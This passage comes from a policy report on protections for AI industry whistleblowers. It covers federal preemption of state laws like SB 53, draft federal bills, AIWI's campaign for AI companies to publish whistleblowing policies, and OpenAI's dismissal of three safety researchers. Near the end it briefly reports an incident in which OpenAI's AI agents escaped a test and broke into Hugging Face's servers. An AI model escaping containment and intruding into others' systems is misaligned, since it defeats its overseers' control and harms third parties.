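1. It would remove state safety standards, which define what employees can report.
2. It would hollow out state whistleblower laws, which mostly protect reports of violations. Employees would keep only "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist".
3. It would end SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risks that break no law.

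The signers conclude that federal whistleblower protections "must never be traded for preemption". They want the Grassley bill to set a national minimum that states may exceed.

Besides NWC, the Government Accountability Project and Psst, the signers include the Signals Network, Transparency International U.S., the Anti-Fraud Coalition, Whistleblowers of America, Whistleblower Partners and two smaller groups. The seven individual signers include Daniel Kokotajlo, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. AIWI and Whistleblower Aid did not sign, though Koch had warned in the article with Ganz that a federal moratorium would remove insiders' ability to speak up. That article did not discuss trading state laws for the Grassley bill.

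The first two claims are sound if Congress removes state laws without replacing them, but weaker if it passes the Grassley bill in exchange. The signers write that the bill needs meaningful AI laws to reach its potential, because employees would otherwise have few violations to report. But the only violations the bill covers are federal ones, so removing state laws would not reduce its coverage. The bill's protection for reports of danger would also more than replace SB 53's, since it covers more people and smaller dangers.

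The trade would give up the power to act on a report. If an employee reveals that a company is ignoring its safety plan, California can seek a penalty under SB 53. Without that law, an official might receive the same report and have no way to respond. The signers also make this point, and it is the best reason to refuse the trade. California employees would also lose the anonymous channel, which the Grassley bill does not require.

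The letter's signers cite the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They write that no OpenAI employee would have had legal protection for reporting the warning signs outside the company. SB 53 would not normally have protected such a report either, because it would have concerned only one person and none of the kinds of incident the law lists.

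### The case for one national rule

The best argument for a national rule is that the federal government is more capable of enforcing one. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that serious AI risks are national security matters, and that states lack the expertise and resources to manage them. For example, California cannot do much about companies that publish vague safety plans. Bullock says xAI meets SB 53's requirements with a "barebones" plan, whereas a federal agency could set minimum standards for what the plans contain. A national rule could also help whistleblowers directly, because their protection would no longer depend on which state they work in.

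This is a good case for a federal law, but Congress could pass one without abolishing state laws. Federal agencies could build their expertise while California kept SB 53. A federal floor would benefit workers in every state without taking protections away from those in states with stronger laws.

The case for preemption also depends on companies being unable to reasonably comply with many different laws. That could become a serious problem if states set conflicting rules for how to train models, but it has not happened so far with frontier safety laws. Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as "substantially identical". Complying with several states' whistleblower rules is even easier, because a company that does not retaliate against whistleblowers complies with all of them.

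It may also be impossible to get any federal law through Congress without preemption. Bullock would accept a deal that replaced state rules on transparency, incident reporting and audits with strong federal ones. The letter's "never" rules out accepting even narrow preemption in exchange for whistleblower protections. That makes sense as a bargaining position, but a narrow deal could leave AI workers better protected than they are now.

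### The Great American AI Act

Nine days after the letter, President Trump signed an executive order against what it called "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The San Francisco Public Press reports that the order directed the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained in force.

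New York adopted its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, that same month. The legislature first passed a version with its own protections for employees and contractors, but the final law relies on the state's general whistleblower statute.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had introduced the House version of the Grassley bill, but the new draft offered whistleblowers much less, protecting only employees who reported violations of federal AI law. Bullock says this protection would add little because California and other states already protect such reports, but that Trahan's office seemed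 willing to strengthen it.

The draft left out SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risks when no law has been broken. It also had no anonymous reporting channel and no duty to tell employees their rights, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) is therefore too generous in saying the draft would "elevate" leading state whistleblower laws to national standards.

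The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but kept general laws, including labour and workplace protections. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois most. California's general whistleblower law would have survived, but it is less clear whether SB 53's whistleblower provisions would have. California could argue that they regulate employment, while a company could reply that they apply only to frontier AI developers.

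New York's workers would have been safer because their protection for reporting dangers is in a general law, which would have survived even if the RAISE Act's safety rules had not. A broad law covering every industry may therefore be a more durable protection for whistleblowers than a special law for AI.

The draft also addressed one complaint in the December letter, that supporters of preemption offered no federal standards in return. It contained transparency rules, incident reporting and independent audits, so employees would still have had AI laws whose violations they could report. But as written, it did not include the Grassley bill's protections, which made it worse for whistleblowers than the deal the signers had rejected in advance. None of the five groups appears to have taken a public position on the draft. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according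 to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

In July, House members introduced parts of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan has since revised it. By early December 2026, it was one of three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). On safety rules, at least, all three would set the kind of federal floor the letter's signers wanted.

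## The campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies

Whatever Congress decides, many AI workers who find a danger will raise it inside the company first. Three-quarters of the whistleblowers who won SEC awards had first reported their concerns internally, according to the agency's 2021 annual report. The company's whistleblowing policy partly determines what happens next. It sets out who can report a concern, where to send it and what protection the company promises. In mid-2025, almost every leading AI company kept its policy private.

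On July 30, 2025, AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign at the National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. More than 30 organisations and experts backed it, according to the launch post, *AI Companies*. The signatories include NWC, the Government Accountability Project and Psst, as well as Transparency International, the Signals Network, Encode, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on AI risk), Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig. Whistleblower Aid is not on the list and does not appear to have commented on the campaign.

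### The two demands

The campaign asks every company to reach at least Level 1, which means publishing its full policy. On the campaign's web page, AIWI says the policy should define who is protected and what they can report. It should also describe the reporting channels, how investigations work and how long they take, how to appeal, and when employees may go to the authorities or the public. A company stays at Level 0 if it only announces that it has a policy, promises not to retaliate and gives a contact address.

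Level 2 means publishing evidence of how well the system works. AIWI gives these examples:

- the number of reports the company received and resolved
- summaries of the outcomes and of what the company put right
- complaints of retaliation, and what became of the whistleblowers, such as the percentage who left the company
- whistleblowers' satisfaction with the process and the outcome, and how often they appealed
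- the percentage of reports that were anonymous, over time
- evidence that employees know about, understand and trust the system, for instance from anonymous surveys
- evidence of regular reviews and improvements, ideally from an independent auditor

AIWI warns that a low number of reports is not necessarily good. It cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which linked more reports to fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, and it may exist because well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws, but it suggests that having no reports is little evidence that a company is well run.

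AIWI rated six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. All six had disclosed that they had a policy, but only OpenAI had published it, in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. None had reached Level 2.

### The case for publishing

If policies are public, employees can compare them before they need one, for instance when choosing between job offers. They can also read their own company's policy without drawing attention to themselves. One AI worker told AIWI in an anonymous survey that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures, and a former insider said managers automatically found out when someone took training on the procedures. These are individual accounts, and although AIWI says a large share of the insiders it interviewed did not know or understand their company's system, it gives no figures.

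Publishing a policy also lets outsiders find gaps in it. In AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), reviewers including Psst's Jennifer Gibson criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy for giving the legal team control of reports. The legal team's main duty is to protect the company, so it has a conflict of interest when an employee reports the company's conduct.

NWC advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports. Its support for the campaign is consistent with this advice, since a published policy at least tells workers whether the lawyers are in charge. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (December 2025) backed NWC's warning by stating that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. That does not show how often an internal report leads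 to retaliation, because most whistleblowers start internally and employers can only punish reports they know about.

AIWI also argues that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets. This argument is convincing for Level 1, since a policy describes procedures, not technology. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. That objection concerns what employees might disclose, so it gives companies no reason to hide the policy itself. Level 2 needs more care, because a summary of an unusual case could reveal who reported it. Companies could avoid this by publishing totals and leaving out identifying details.

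Companies in other industries already do much of what AIWI wants. The chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro publish their whistleblowing policies. Of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study, 54% publish statistics on whistleblowing cases.

### What the ratings leave out

AIWI rates how open companies are, not how well they protect whistleblowers, so a company could publish a terrible policy and still get a "Yes" at Level 1. AIWI admits this on the campaign page and adds that managers can ignore even an excellent policy or retaliate informally.

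The Level 1 criteria blur this distinction slightly, because they include a clear statement that employees have enforceable rights. AIWI gave OpenAI a "Yes" even though its reviewers found it unclear whether employees could enforce the 2024 policy. This does not break AIWI's rules, because it calls its criteria examples, but a "Yes" does not mean that reporting is safe for workers.

A good internal policy also can't help much when the company's leaders are the problem. Blueprint for Free Speech, one of the signatories, calls internal channels "only part of the puzzle" in its statement *AI Companies* and says whistleblowers need regulators to turn to when those channels fail.

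### What the companies have done since

By early December 2026, only one of the five companies that had kept their policies private was known to have published a policy, and it was partial. No company had reached Level 2.

#### OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI expanded its policy from three pages to 13. AIWI had made 13 recommendations for improving the old version, and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical:

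- The compliance team now coordinates the handling of reports, which reduces the legal team's role.
- AI safety concerns have their own category and review process. Employees can report unsafe model outputs, for example, or breaches of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks.
- OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it also promises to check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

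AIWI found that large gaps remained in OpenAI's policy. The policy does not make the company's promises against retaliation binding beyond what the law already requires. It does not explain how independent the compliance team is from executives or how a whistleblower could appeal, and it does not mention any monitoring of how well the system works.

The policy also omits some of SB 53's requirements for internal channels, such as monthly updates to the whistleblower, though OpenAI may meet them anyway. It lets all employees use the anonymous channel, which is more than the law requires. AIWI took this as a sign that OpenAI regards all of them as covered employees, though a court might not.

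There is no good evidence that the campaign caused the revision. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived. SB 53 took effect the same month, and the new policy links to the California attorney general's page for whistleblowers. AIWI's advice may still have influenced some details.

#### Anthropic

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* reported that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy but planned to share more soon. Anthropic had published one by December 18, but it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes as a framework for managing potential catastrophic risks from models. Separate policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover lawbreaking and other misconduct.

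Anthropic employees can report anonymously through an outside service. Reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, or to its president if they concern that officer. Sending reports to a senior executive raises the same worry about independence as OpenAI's policy, and outsiders can discuss it only because Anthropic published its policy.

AIWI praised Anthropic for promising to monitor compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews, a promise no other frontier company had made publicly. Anthropic would reach Level 2 if it regularly published the results. AIWI also wanted to know the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the law protects employees who report these breaches internally.

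Karl Koch told Transformer, in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that he welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. But California had adopted SB 53 three months earlier, and its rules on internal channels were about to take effect, so the law may have contributed to the decision. Anthropic does not appear to have credited either the law or the campaign.

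In June 2026, AIWI's campaign page still marked Anthropic "No" at Level 1. The page was probably out of date, because it also listed OpenAI as the only company to have published anything, though AIWI had counted Anthropic as the second in its December article.

#### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral

AIWI wrote in December 2025 that these four companies had published none of their whistleblowing policies or only fragments of them. It said again in January that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs, and no later publication by any of the four can be found. xAI said it had a non-public policy in its response to the survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

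A study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands placed Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three, according to AIWI. The investment firm Trillium has asked Google to have its policies reviewed.

One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI had the most detailed published whistleblowing policy of any frontier company when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* covered the dismissals on October 1, 2026.

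OpenAI said on October 9 that the researchers had committed a "breach of trust" and had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). That setting makes it harder to check what the researchers shared, but does not show that they shared anything confidential.

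The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Each also gave a separate account:

- **Korbak** was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job.
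- **Balesni** was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning possible to monitor. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- **Wang** said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still access because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes.

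A published policy could have settled what the rules were by stating what employees may tell an outside evaluator and whether raising a concern with one counts as a protected report. At Level 1, AIWI also asks companies to publish the most relevant underlying policies, which could include the rules on sensitive information that OpenAI says the researchers broke. Outsiders could then judge whether those rules were as clear as OpenAI claims.

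But no policy could show what the researchers shared or why OpenAI dismissed them. On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but it is unclear whether any of the three had made a protected disclosure. The Grassley bill might not have helped Korbak, because it does not list outside evaluators among the people who can receive a protected disclosure.

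Tech Policy Press describes a similar dispute from January 2026. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch, and said it was for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. According to the article, almost nobody could prove that the dismissal was retaliation. A court could at least order both sides to produce evidence, which neither a policy nor a campaign can do.

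Level 2 figures would not settle such cases either, because OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking out and would presumably not count these dismissals as retaliation. An independent auditor with access to the files would be much more useful.

Level 2 could help more with warnings that a company ignores. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. It is unclear whether the two employees used the formal reporting channel. If they did, an honest summary of outcomes would have included a safety warning that led to no change.

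Founders of two of the five groups have commented on the October dismissals. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Psst's Amber Scorah and the AI researcher Alex Turner wrote that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. They argue that under voluntary self-policing, AI companies share only what they want. That is also a problem for Publish Your Policies, because a company with a bad record has little reason to volunteer Level 2 figures. NWC, the Government Accountability Project and Whistleblower Aid do not appear to have commented publicly on the dismissals.
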